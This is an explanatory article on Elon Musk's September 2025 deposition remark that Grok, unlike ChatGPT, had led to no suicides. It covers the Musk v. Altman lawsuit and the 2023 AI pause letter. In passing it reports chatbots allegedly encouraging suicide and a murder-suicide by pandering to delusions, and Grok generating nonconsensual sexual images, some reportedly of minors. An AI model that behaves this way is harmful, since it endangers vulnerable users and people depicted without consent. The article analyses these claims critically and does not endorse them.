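# Musk's deposition claim that ChatGPT, unlike Grok, led to suicides

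## What was Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about?

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of abandoning the charitable purpose he had helped fund. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned him under oath in September 2025, he said that nobody had killed themselves because of Grok "but apparently they have because of ChatGPT". The lawsuit concerned Musk's donations and OpenAI's legal form, not suicide. Safety came up through his argument about how the pursuit of profit affects an AI laboratory.

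### From nonprofit to business

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 with a small team of researchers. They wanted someone other than Google to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can match or beat people at most kinds of mental work. That June, Altman had sent Musk a plan, which the judge later quoted in her account of the undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under the plan, a foundation would own the technology and "safety should be a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all." The founding certificate made OpenAI a nonprofit that could not be run for anyone's private gain. It also promised to release technology openly "when applicable", a qualifier that gave OpenAI considerable discretion.

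Musk was among the largest donors. In March 2025, the judge wrote that he had given more than $44 million, but in January 2026 the judge put the total at about $38 million, including $12.7 million in office rent. OpenAI's lawyers often compare either figure with the $1 billion they say he had pledged.

By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not cover the computing power they needed. The two sides disagree about what happened next, and each has emails that support its account. Musk says he insisted that OpenAI remain a charity. In September 2017 he wrote to the other founders that they should either "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop paying until they committed themselves. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman's private notes from that November, which came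 out in the lawsuit, are awkward for OpenAI. He wrote that "it was a lie" if the company turned itself into a business three months later.

By contrast, OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaims that Musk had agreed a for-profit company was necessary, but wanted to be its chief executive with a majority of the shares and of the board. According to OpenAI, he sent that angry email only after his partners refused, and then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". The judge's account of the undisputed facts also includes the Tesla proposal, though she added that Musk had insisted throughout those talks that OpenAI stay a "philanthropic endeavor".

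Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. Investors could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap was "north of $250 billion". OpenAI moved all its staff and nearly all its intellectual property into the new entity. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet in 2018 and a draft of the announcement days before its release. Musk answered neither, though he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, and agreed to invest a further $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT.

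Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and announced it that July. It was a public benefit corporation from the start, meaning a for-profit company that may weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, when its business also became a public benefit corporation. Microsoft held 27 per cent of it, and OpenAI said the nonprofit was still in control.

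### Why Musk said this was a matter of safety

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in a California state court in San Francisco. In that *Complaint*, Musk (2024) described AGI as perhaps the greatest threat to human existence and called it especially dangerous "in the hands of a closed, for-profit company like Google". He argued that OpenAI was meant to be the opposite of such a company but had become one by 2023, because it kept the design of its model GPT-4 secret for reasons "primarily driven by commercial considerations, not safety". He again linked profit to danger in the federal case that followed, where the *Complaint* (2024) alleges that Altman won him over by promising a "safer, more open course than profit-driven tech giants".

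Musk's reasoning is roughly that advanced AI may do great harm, so its makers must sometimes go slowly or hold a product back. A company that owes its investors a return has reasons to do neither, because delay reduces revenue and lets competitors get ahead. Those reasons are weaker or absent for a charity, so turning the charity into a business removes a safeguard, even if every employee means well. This argument could also explain how a remark about suicides came up in a dispute over corporate structure. According to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* (2026), Musk's position was that OpenAI had neglected its users' safety as it raced to commercialise.

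The argument is serious, and many people with no stake in the dispute hold some form of it. But Musk was an odd person to make it, because if investors' money corrupts a laboratory's judgement about safety, it should corrupt xAI's too, and OpenAI would hardly have been freer of that influence under Tesla than with Microsoft. The argument also ties safety to openness, but the two can conflict, since publishing the design of a dangerous system makes it available to everyone. Musk seems to have accepted this at the time. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, Sutskever proposed in January 2016 that the laboratory become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

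In response, Altman testified at the trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's main answer, though, concerned Musk's motives. The company called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, and Altman described it as an attempt to use the courts to slow down a competitor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). On its web page about the dispute, OpenAI still attributes the litigation to jealousy, regret and a "desire to derail a competing AI company". Some of Musk's actions support this. He added xAI as a plaintiff in November 2024, and one of the orders he sought would have stopped OpenAI from discouraging its investors from backing rivals. In February 2025 he and a group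 of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the charity he said he was protecting. But a selfish motive does not make a claim unsound, and the judge's later decision is hard to reconcile with the word "baseless".

### Two years of narrowing

Musk based his state case on what he called the "Founding Agreement", a contract not set out in any single document. OpenAI's lawyers said he had assembled it from the founding certificate, an email exchange and a blog post, and they asked the court to dismiss the case. Musk withdrew the case on 11 June 2024, the day before the hearing, and Fortune (2024) noted that he gave no explanation.

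Musk filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August 2024, with new lawyers and fifteen claims, including racketeering. The case was *Musk v. Altman*, number 4:24-cv-04722, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. By November, Musk had expanded the suit to twenty-six claims and added Microsoft as a defendant.

Musk then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that freezes matters until the trial, to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit enterprise and several of its business practices. The judge refused on 4 March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) states that no contract or gift document set conditions on his donations. There were only emails, which the judge called "highly suggestive", and she considered it a "toss-up" whether they had created a charitable trust. That was not enough for an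 injunction, which requires the plaintiff to show that he will probably win. But she also thought the public would suffer serious harm if a charity's money had paid for a business, and she offered an early trial on that part of the case. She expected that the full case would not be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028.

So Gonzalez Rogers split the case and postponed the antitrust and advertising claims to a later phase. OpenAI and Microsoft tried once more to avoid a jury by moving for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a claim without a trial because nobody disputes the facts that matter. On 15 January 2026 she denied OpenAI's motion on every claim. She dismissed two claims against Microsoft but kept a third, that it had knowingly helped OpenAI to break its duties. Her ruling meant that a reasonable jury could find for Musk, not that he was right.

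On 24 April, three days before the trial began, the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims. He said he wanted to streamline the case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that he had little left to gain from them because he no longer sought compensation for himself, without which he could not get punitive damages for fraud.

Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained. One was breach of charitable trust, the claim that someone took assets given for a charitable purpose and used them for something else. A donation to a charity's general funds does not create such a trust, but a donation for a particular purpose can, as when a donor gives a hospital money for medical research. Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it make its technology open source. Neither term concerned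 safety, so proof that ChatGPT had hurt people would not have shown a breach, though it might have affected a jury's view of the company.

Unjust enrichment is the claim that someone has kept a benefit that in fairness belongs to another, and it does not require a signed contract. Musk argued that OpenAI had broken an understanding with him about what his money was for and should not keep the proceeds. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that he wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, the company's nonprofit status restored, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts.

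OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had filed both claims too late. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, after which a court must reject a claim if the defendant objects. The lawyers said Musk had known what he was complaining about since 2017, or at the latest since 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. Musk replied that the change had been gradual and that he understood its extent only in 2023, with the $10 billion Microsoft deal. In January the judge left it to the jury to decide whether he had sued in time.

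### Deposition, pretrial rulings and jury

Much of the evidence on both sides came from depositions. In a deposition, the other side's lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, and the testimony is recorded and transcribed. The lawyers use it to find out what the witness will say and to hold him to it afterwards. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, quoted Musk's testimony that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled" to the judge as proof that he had sued too late. Most of what a witness says in a deposition never reaches a jury. The opposing lawyers also choose the subjects, so a deposition is a poor guide to what a witness would have raised himself.

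Musk's comparison of Grok and ChatGPT became public in late February 2026, and some early coverage got the trial date wrong. The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has 'Cleaner Track Record'*, for example, expected a trial "next month", meaning March. On 7 January, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) had given the date as 30 March, but by 16 January, about six weeks before the transcript came out, the trial had been moved to late April. Jury selection began on Monday 27 April, and Reuters expected opening arguments the next day, which is why some reports give the 28th as the start.

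In the weeks before a trial, each side usually asks the judge to keep certain evidence from the jury, for example because it is irrelevant or more likely to prejudice jurors than to inform them. These requests are called motions in limine. Gonzalez Rogers ruled on several of them at a hearing on 13 March. She barred OpenAI's lawyers from bringing up Musk's ketamine use, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). The two sides argued separately, and at greater length, over how much the jury could hear about the dangers of AI.

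The jury was advisory, so its verdict would guide Judge Gonzalez Rogers but not bind her. She would decide whether Musk had proved his claims and, if he had, she alone would decide the remedies in a second phase. There was no second phase, because the nine jurors found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late and, as Fortune (2026) reported, the judge agreed.

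## What did Musk say in the deposition, and how was it answered?

Musk gave his deposition on video in September 2025, about seven months before the trial. In a sentence that later made headlines, he said, "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok, but apparently they have because of ChatGPT." The Hans India printed the whole sentence and Bizz Buzz quoted both halves in the same words, so there is little doubt about the wording, though the circumstances are less clear.

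### The question behind the remark

OpenAI's lawyers had been asking Musk about the pause letter, a March 2023 open letter he signed that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither newspaper printed the question that preceded the remark, gave the day of the session or named the lawyer. The session was over by 17 October 2025, because in a motion filed that day OpenAI (2025) complained that Musk, "pressed under oath" about his contract claim, had offered "no facts, only evasion". Lawyers from two firms signed on to that motion, including William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Savitt cross-examined Musk at the trial, but that does not show that he questioned him in September.

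How to read Musk's answer depends on the lawyer's question, which is missing. If the lawyer asked outright whether xAI was safer than OpenAI, Musk was answering the question and cited the deaths as an example. If the lawyer asked only why Musk had signed a letter, he brought up the deaths himself, and the remark looks more like a prepared line. The newspapers' quotes fit both readings.

### Three claims that need different evidence

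Musk was making three claims at once:

- xAI puts safety first more than OpenAI does.
- Nobody has died by suicide because of Grok.
- People have died by suicide because of ChatGPT.

Any one of the three claims could be true while the other two were false, though they are easy to confuse because each seems to support the others. For example, a careful company with a huge number of users might have deaths connected to its product, while a careless one with few users might have none.

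The claim about priorities concerns what the two companies test, whom they employ to do it, and whether they ever hold a product back. Deaths are at best indirect evidence of these things. Musk's own words are also hardest to establish for this claim. Bizz Buzz only paraphrased him, and The Hans India wrote that he was positioning Grok as the safer alternative. The Hans India's headline puts "Cleaner Track Record" in quotation marks, but the article doesn't attribute the phrase to him.

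To know that Grok had led to no suicides, Musk would have needed to know of every suicide among its users and what part, if any, the chatbot had played in each. Nobody has that information about any chatbot. As the head of xAI, he was well placed to know whether a family had complained to the company or sued it, so his answer is reasonable evidence that he had heard of no such case by September 2025, but little evidence of anything more.

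The claim about ChatGPT depends on the words "because of". Someone who uses a chatbot heavily and then dies by suicide did not necessarily die because of the chatbot, and a plaintiff who alleges that the chatbot caused the death still has to prove it. The Hans India explained the remark as a reference to the lawsuits "currently facing OpenAI", but it wrote this in February 2026, five months after Musk spoke, so he cannot have been referring to any suits filed in between.

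Musk qualified the claim about ChatGPT with "apparently" but stated the one about Grok without a qualifier, though the Grok claim needed one more. He could at least have pointed to grieving families and court papers for the deaths linked to ChatGPT, while his only basis for saying that none were linked to Grok was that he had not heard of any. It would have been honest to add "as far as I know." His wording gives listeners the impression that the claim about Grok is the better supported of the two.

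### What the oath adds

News reports emphasized that Musk was under oath. A witness can be punished for lying under oath, but repeating a mistaken report in good faith is not lying. By adding "apparently", Musk made clear that he was passing on something he had heard. Even if every suit against OpenAI failed, his answer would still be true in the narrow sense that it described how things appeared to him.

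American courts generally confine ordinary witnesses to what they saw or heard themselves. They also exclude most hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied the hearsay rule to depositions in this case. Musk's side wanted to use testimony in which Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, answered questions about a *Wall Street Journal* article on Altman's removal as chief executive. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the judge excluded the passages that quoted the article or responded to the quotations, because no witness at the trial had written it. She refused to let Musk bring it in through what she called a "backdoor". She allowed testimony about an article in *The Economist* because McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner,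 had written it. She told the parties to handle similar disputes the same way.

Like McCauley with the *Journal* article, Musk could report only that other people said ChatGPT had led to suicides. No account of the deposition suggests that he had known any of the dead, read their conversations with the chatbot or investigated their deaths. A doctor, a relative or an engineer who had read the chat logs could have given evidence about a particular death.

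The rules of evidence also made the answer more useful to OpenAI than to Musk. A party may use an opponent's own statements against him, so OpenAI's lawyers could have tried to play the answer to the jury, perhaps to raise the subject of Grok's record. Musk could not have offered it himself as proof that ChatGPT had killed people.

### AGI, Larry Page and the $100 million

In other testimony released at the same time, Musk called artificial general intelligence inherently risky, as he has for years. He also repeated his account of why OpenAI exists, saying he feared Google would dominate AI and found his conversations with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, "alarming". Musk said Page did not seem to take the dangers seriously.

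Musk told the same story at the trial. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that on his first afternoon on the stand, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to Page and warned the jurors that AI "could kill us all". The story helps Musk's case because it makes safety the reason for the charity, but it rests largely on his recollection of private conversations. Savitt challenged that kind of evidence in cross-examination. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he mocked Musk for portraying himself as "the paladin of safety and regulation" and asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that his meeting with President Obama was about AI safety.

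Musk's admission about money did him more damage. In 2023 he posted on X that he was confused about how "a non-profit to which I donated ~$100M" had become a for-profit company worth $30 billion. In the deposition he conceded that the $100 million figure was a mistake. Bizz Buzz reported that he revised it to about $44.8 million, the figure in his own complaint. At the trial the lawyers used the judge's lower total of about $38 million.

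The difference is large relative to OpenAI's funding at the time. According to its tax filings, which OpenAI cited in the October motion, its donors gave a total of about $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020. A gift of $100 million would have been three quarters of that. Musk's $38 million was about 29 per cent, or closer to a fifth if the tax filings leave out the office rent he paid.

OpenAI's lawyers also argued in the same motion that Musk had made no cash donations to OpenAI. He had paid the money into two donor-advised funds and to YC, which acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor. A donor-advised fund is an account run by a charity. The donor takes a tax deduction at once, but the charity then owns the money and the donor can only recommend where it should go. A fiscal sponsor accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project that does not yet have its own tax exemption. The lawyers reasoned that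 Musk had given up control of the money before any of it reached OpenAI, so he had no right to sue over how OpenAI spent it. This technical argument did not persuade the judge to stop the case before trial.

At the trial Savitt put the 2023 post and the deposition in front of Musk together. TechYes' *I did say that i would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) describes the exchange. Musk agreed that he had spoken of committing up to a billion dollars and said he gave less because he lost faith in the mission. He then began to list other things he had contributed, including his reputation and the name OpenAI, until the judge directed him to answer the question. "In monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," he said. His last quarterly payment of $5 million was in May 2017, and he stopped paying the rent in 2020. (PBS dated the whole $38 million to the period from December 2015 to May 2017,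 which fits the quarterly payments but not the rent.)

Even then, Musk did not fully abandon the old figure. Ruwitch (2026), reporting for NPR, wrote that he told the court "these things have value" and valued his money and intangible contributions at more than $100 million in total. He may well have been worth that much to OpenAI in its first years, since a famous backer attracts staff and other donors. But his post had said "donated", and he had already accepted in the deposition that the figure was wrong.

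Musk had publicly given a figure for his own donations that was more than twice the true amount, although he could have checked it in his own records. That error has no direct bearing on suicides, but it affects how much weight to give his confident statements of fact. He had no comparable records of what Grok's users had or had not done. Witnesses' credibility also mattered in the lawsuit. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, quoted the judge as saying in January that the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify".

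### How the transcript became public

Lawyers normally keep deposition transcripts themselves and attach pages to a motion when they want the judge to read something. Anything they file goes onto the public docket unless the judge agrees to seal it or lets them redact parts. In the public version of OpenAI's October motion, for example, the sentence accusing Musk of "evasion" ends in a colon followed by a blank.

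A first large batch of evidence came out in early January 2026. Heath went through thousands of newly unsealed pages, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and several former OpenAI executives and directors. He did not list Musk's deposition among them.

The remark surfaced about six weeks later and was circulating by 27 February. Both sides filed motions in limine in the same few days, on or about 24 February. MLex's *Musk files motions in limine seeking to limit scope of California trial* (2026) reported on Musk's motions the next day and noted that he wanted to block evidence about xAI's practices. The Daily Journal's *Musk, OpenAI seek to bar each other's evidence for fraud trial* (2026) followed a day later.

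The deposition transcript may well have become public with Musk's own motion about xAI, since the subject and timing both fit. In that motion, he asked the judge to exclude all documents and testimony about xAI's business and competitive practices and about Grok, as irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial. His lawyers attached fourteen exhibits that included deposition testimony. The judge later declined to exclude those exhibits on the grounds he gave. Her order identifies them only by number and doesn't name or quote the witnesses, so it's unclear from the order whether the exhibits included the sentence about suicides. The transcript could also have come from one of the motions that OpenAI and Microsoft were filing in the same round.

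If the guess is right, Musk's lawyers put his boast about Grok on the public record while asking that the jury hear nothing about Grok. That would be proper, since a lawyer who wants to exclude testimony has to show the judge what it is. The request would suggest that they expected the subject of Grok to hurt Musk more than it helped him.

### What the press made of it

Most news accounts reported the remark alongside Grok's own problems. Bizz Buzz and The Hans India pointed out that X, Musk's social network, had just been flooded with nonconsensual nude images that Grok had generated, some reportedly of minors, and that authorities in California and Europe were investigating. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety* drew the same contrast.

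The contrast is fair, within limits. The flood of sexual images came in January 2026, four months after the deposition, so Musk was not concealing it when he spoke. The images count against the broader suggestion that xAI takes more care than OpenAI, but they do not refute a statement about suicides. Readers who saw the remark in February naturally took it as a claim about the present.

Other outlets, some probably using software, introduced errors when they rewrote the story. IBTimes UK's headline has Musk speaking "In Court", and the article says he "urged the court" to consider ChatGPT's safety record, but he was answering a lawyer's questions months before any jury sat. BitcoinWorld's *Explosive* (2026) attributes the testimony to an "October 2024 court filing", but Musk didn't testify until eleven months later.

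The OECD's database of AI incidents distorts the testimony more subtly. The summary in *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), labelled "AI generated", describes Musk as "citing ongoing lawsuits". He cited none in the words that newspapers quoted; their reporters added the lawsuits as an explanation. The database also treated the story as an entry to classify as an AI incident or hazard because it discussed harm to users. However, the testimony contained no new information about any death. Musk was repeating, with an "apparently", reports he had heard that people died because of ChatGPT, and the database recorded this as a further report. Anyone who counts such entries to measure how much harm chatbots do will count some deaths twice.

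### Altman's answer, a month early

OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on the transcript. Its web page about the dispute with Musk, which it has updated since the verdict, covers his lawsuits and what it calls a smear campaign but does not mention the remark. The company had reason to keep quiet because bereaved families were suing it at the time, and rebutting Musk would have drawn more attention to their cases.

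The closest thing to a reply came in an exchange on X on 20 January 2026, before the transcript was public. It began with a news report about a man who killed another person and himself after allegedly using ChatGPT heavily. According to Complex, Musk called this "diabolical" and wrote that ChatGPT had "convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide". He added that AI must seek the truth and "not pander to delusions" to be safe. He then shared a post by an influencer who mostly covers cryptocurrency, which linked ChatGPT to nine deaths since its release in 2022, five of them suicides, and commented, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT."

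In September, Musk had qualified his claim with "apparently." Later, on X, where he was not under oath, he stated as fact that ChatGPT had talked a man into killing. His source for the wider death toll was a stranger's list that mixed suicides with other deaths, and the families' allegations were still unproven.

Altman answered within hours. He called the cases "tragic and complicated" and said OpenAI felt "a huge responsibility" to do its best, NDTV reported. He said that "almost a billion people" used ChatGPT and that some of them might be in "very fragile mental states". According to Asianet Newsable, he also protested that critics pulled the company in opposite directions, and he stressed the need to protect vulnerable users.

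Altman answered carefully and did not say whether ChatGPT had contributed to any of the deaths. The word "complicated" left him room for a defence in court without telling a family that it is wrong. The most substantial part of his answer was the mention of a billion users. Among that many people, some will die by suicide whatever software they use, so a list of nine deaths cannot by itself show that the product is dangerous or that it is safe. A chatbot could worsen the condition of a small share of its users, and even a very small share of a billion is a great many people.

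Altman then criticized Musk's own companies, citing Grok's image scandal, which regulators were already examining, and deaths connected with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026) presented the episode as a quarrel in which each man raised deaths linked to the other's products. Musk has long defended Autopilot much as Altman was now defending ChatGPT, by setting the deaths against the enormous amount of use, so the comparison gave readers a reason to doubt that Musk applies one standard to everybody. Neither man offered any evidence on the separate question of whether ChatGPT had played a part in the nine deaths.

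## Why was Musk asked about the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause?

OpenAI's lawyers asked Musk about the pause letter because he signed it in March 2023, the month he set up xAI. OpenAI accuses him of telling his rivals to stop while he got ready to compete with them. He made his remark about suicides during this questioning, but the deaths cannot have been his reason for signing. ChatGPT was less than four months old at the time, and families first sued OpenAI over suicides in 2025.

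### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the letter went public a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public, verifiable and common to "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

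The signatories wanted a pause because they thought the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They listed the risks as propaganda, the automation of jobs, machines that might replace people and "loss of control of our civilization". They did not mention vulnerable people confiding in chatbots. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) cited a news report of a suicide after a conversation with a "GPT clone". But that was one example in a long page of answers, and the institute warned that the page did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

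The letter's request was narrower than many people remember, since labs could continue research and keep selling their existing products. During the pause, they were to develop shared, independently audited safety rules with outside experts, so that systems would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. They quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now". So OpenAI can hardly dismiss the general idea as a competitor's invention.

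Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter at launch. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 30,000. Pranksters added some fake names early on, before the institute was ready to check them, but Musk's signature was real.

The labs did not pause. Altman complained in April 2023 that the letter left out most of the "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. On the letter's first anniversary, the institute said AI companies had spent the year investing heavily in infrastructure for even larger systems.

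### Thirteen days earlier

Musk had registered his new company on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, the Nevada filing named him as sole director and authorised the company to sell 100 million shares. The secretary was Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's personal wealth. OpenAI says in its counterclaims that Birchall had also incorporated "Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc." in September 2017, on Musk's instructions, intended as the for-profit company under Musk's control that the other founders then refused to join.

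Reporters found the 2023 filing on 14 April, about two weeks after the letter went public. AFP's *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023) immediately noted that Musk had founded an apparent rival to OpenAI despite calling for an "overall pause" in AI development. That phrase overstates what he had signed, but the report was right that his position was awkward. Silicon Republic also relayed a Business Insider report that Musk had recently bought 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, for one of Twitter's data centres. Musk announced xAI on 12 July, when the proposed six-month pause would have been in its fourth month.

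The filing shows that Musk incorporated xAI before he signed the letter. Some accounts reverse the order, including techyes' trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, which says he signed shortly before incorporating the company. The true order is worse for him. If he had signed first, he could have said that he started a company only after he saw that nobody was going to pause.

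### Musk's two explanations

OpenAI had filed counterclaims against Musk in April 2025, five months before the deposition. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to 'take down' AI rival* quotes the allegation that he "quietly created" xAI and days later backed the pause "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". The deposition gave OpenAI's lawyers a chance to get his explanation under oath.

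Musk testified that he signed the letter because "it seemed like a good idea". He said he had wanted to urge caution and wanted safety "to be prioritized". This explanation is plausible but reveals little about his motive. Someone who signed out of fear and someone who signed to slow down a competitor could both give it, and it wouldn't show that either was lying.

Savitt returned to the subject in the first week of the trial. After asking whether xAI had made its own advanced versions of Grok open source ("No, but it will," Musk said), he asked why Musk had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. According to techyes, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed.

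That is a poor answer to the question. An appeal that binds nobody works only by persuasion, and people are entitled to know whether the person persuading them has money at stake. The other signatures don't help his answer either, since very few of those people had founded an AI company two weeks before. In his September deposition, Musk had presented his signature as an effort to put safety first, but in front of the jury he played it down. The two answers don't contradict each other, because a person can sign something for good reasons and still think it a small thing.

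The list of signatories makes the silence more noticeable, because people signed with their affiliations. Emad Mostaque is listed as chief executive of Stability AI and Connor Leahy as chief executive of Conjecture, both AI companies, so a reader could see that these men had an interest and take it into account. Musk is listed as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter".

In his defence, the Nevada filing was a public record, and Silicon Republic wrote that rumours about his plans had been going around for a while. Readers who knew that Tesla develops self-driving software would also have known that he had an interest in AI. Still, he had a new and more direct interest, which the list did not show.

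### Was the letter a way to hold OpenAI back?

OpenAI's accusation needs four things to be true:

- Musk already planned to compete with OpenAI when he signed.
- A pause would have helped him do it.
- He kept quiet about xAI so that his signature would look disinterested.
- He signed for the sake of that advantage.

Musk almost certainly planned to compete. A company called X.AI, a reported order for thousands of chips and a public launch four months later are hard to explain in any other way, although the registration alone would prove little because registering a company is cheap.

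The terms of the proposed pause favoured a newcomer such as xAI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, so the pause would have covered any stronger model it wanted to train. xAI had no model, and could have hired staff, bought chips and trained anything up to the level of GPT-4 within those terms. The Future of Life Institute said that its request concerned only "a very small pool of actors".

The advantage looks modest, though. The institute said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and xAI's own history supports this. xAI acknowledged that Grok was still behind GPT-4 when it introduced the model in November 2023, more than seven months after the letter. And if, as Altman said, OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to for some time, a training ban would have hurt it less than the counterclaims imply. The ban would still have hurt OpenAI somewhat, because it also covered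 smaller improvements on GPT-4, and "at least" six months might have become a year.

No one has shown that Musk set the letter's terms, either. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. The institute says the other signatories learned of the letter only when asked to sign. Musk had pledged $10 million to the institute in 2015, but that is weak evidence that he helped write a letter eight years later.

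Musk stayed silent about xAI, but any explanation of why is a guess. Founders often keep a new company quiet for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting competitors to know whom they are trying to hire. In the reported exchange, Musk gave no such reason when Savitt asked him.

The remaining claim, about why he signed, matters most and is the hardest to prove. Musk's best evidence is that he was publicly warning about advanced AI by 2014 and, in January 2015, joined Stephen Hawking and dozens of researchers in signing an earlier open letter, which called for work on how to avoid AI's "pitfalls". That letter came eight years before xAI existed, so he did not invent his fears in March 2023 to hinder a competitor.

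But his fears have seldom led him to slow down. In the emails that OpenAI chose to quote in its counterclaims, Musk responds to danger by pushing to build faster, under his own direction. In 2017 he argued that OpenAI should "change course" from its nonprofit structure because China was determined to get whatever it developed. In the negotiations that followed over control of the planned for-profit company, Sutskever told him, "absolute control is extremely important to you", and warned of an "AGI dictatorship". After those negotiations failed, Musk said that OpenAI was bound to lose to Google and called for "immediate and dramatic action", by which he meant attaching it to Tesla. He backed a pause in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead and he was starting from nothing.

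The most likely explanation may be that Musk thinks AI is dangerous mainly when other people control it. If so, he would have seen holding OpenAI back and starting xAI as parts of the same safety plan. He could then have told the truth in the deposition and still had the motive OpenAI accuses him of. This is conjecture about his state of mind, based on a handful of emails his opponents selected, but it fits both his early warnings and the timing, which neither side's version does very well.

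Musk also relied on his co-signers, at the trial and, less directly, when he said that he was urging caution. Many of them had nothing to gain. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, runs the research institute Mila, whose *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* announced his support. Russell is a professor at Berkeley, though he later became Musk's expert witness in this case. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so they were asking their own employer to pause. These signatures are good evidence that a sensible person could sign out of concern alone, but they are weak evidence about Musk's motives, because he had an interest that these people lacked.

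OpenAI can also point out that xAI had released Grok 3, a model well beyond GPT-4, by February 2025, so Musk went on to do what he had asked others not to do. This is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because the signatories wanted all labs to stop together. Once that failed, a lab that stopped alone would have fallen behind without slowing the others, and many people who favour a common pause reason this way. Musk's decision to enter the race at all is harder to defend. When he signed a letter complaining that too many companies were competing too fast, he had just founded another one. According to *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026), the judge also remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

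The dates and the silence together make it probable that Musk saw the advantage in a pause, but they do not show that he would have refused to sign the letter without that advantage.

### Why his motive mattered to the jury

Even if OpenAI is right that Musk signed purely to hurt a competitor, the letter's warning could still be correct. His motives don't affect whether the labs understand the systems they are building, and they don't weaken the reasons Bengio, who also signed, had for worrying.

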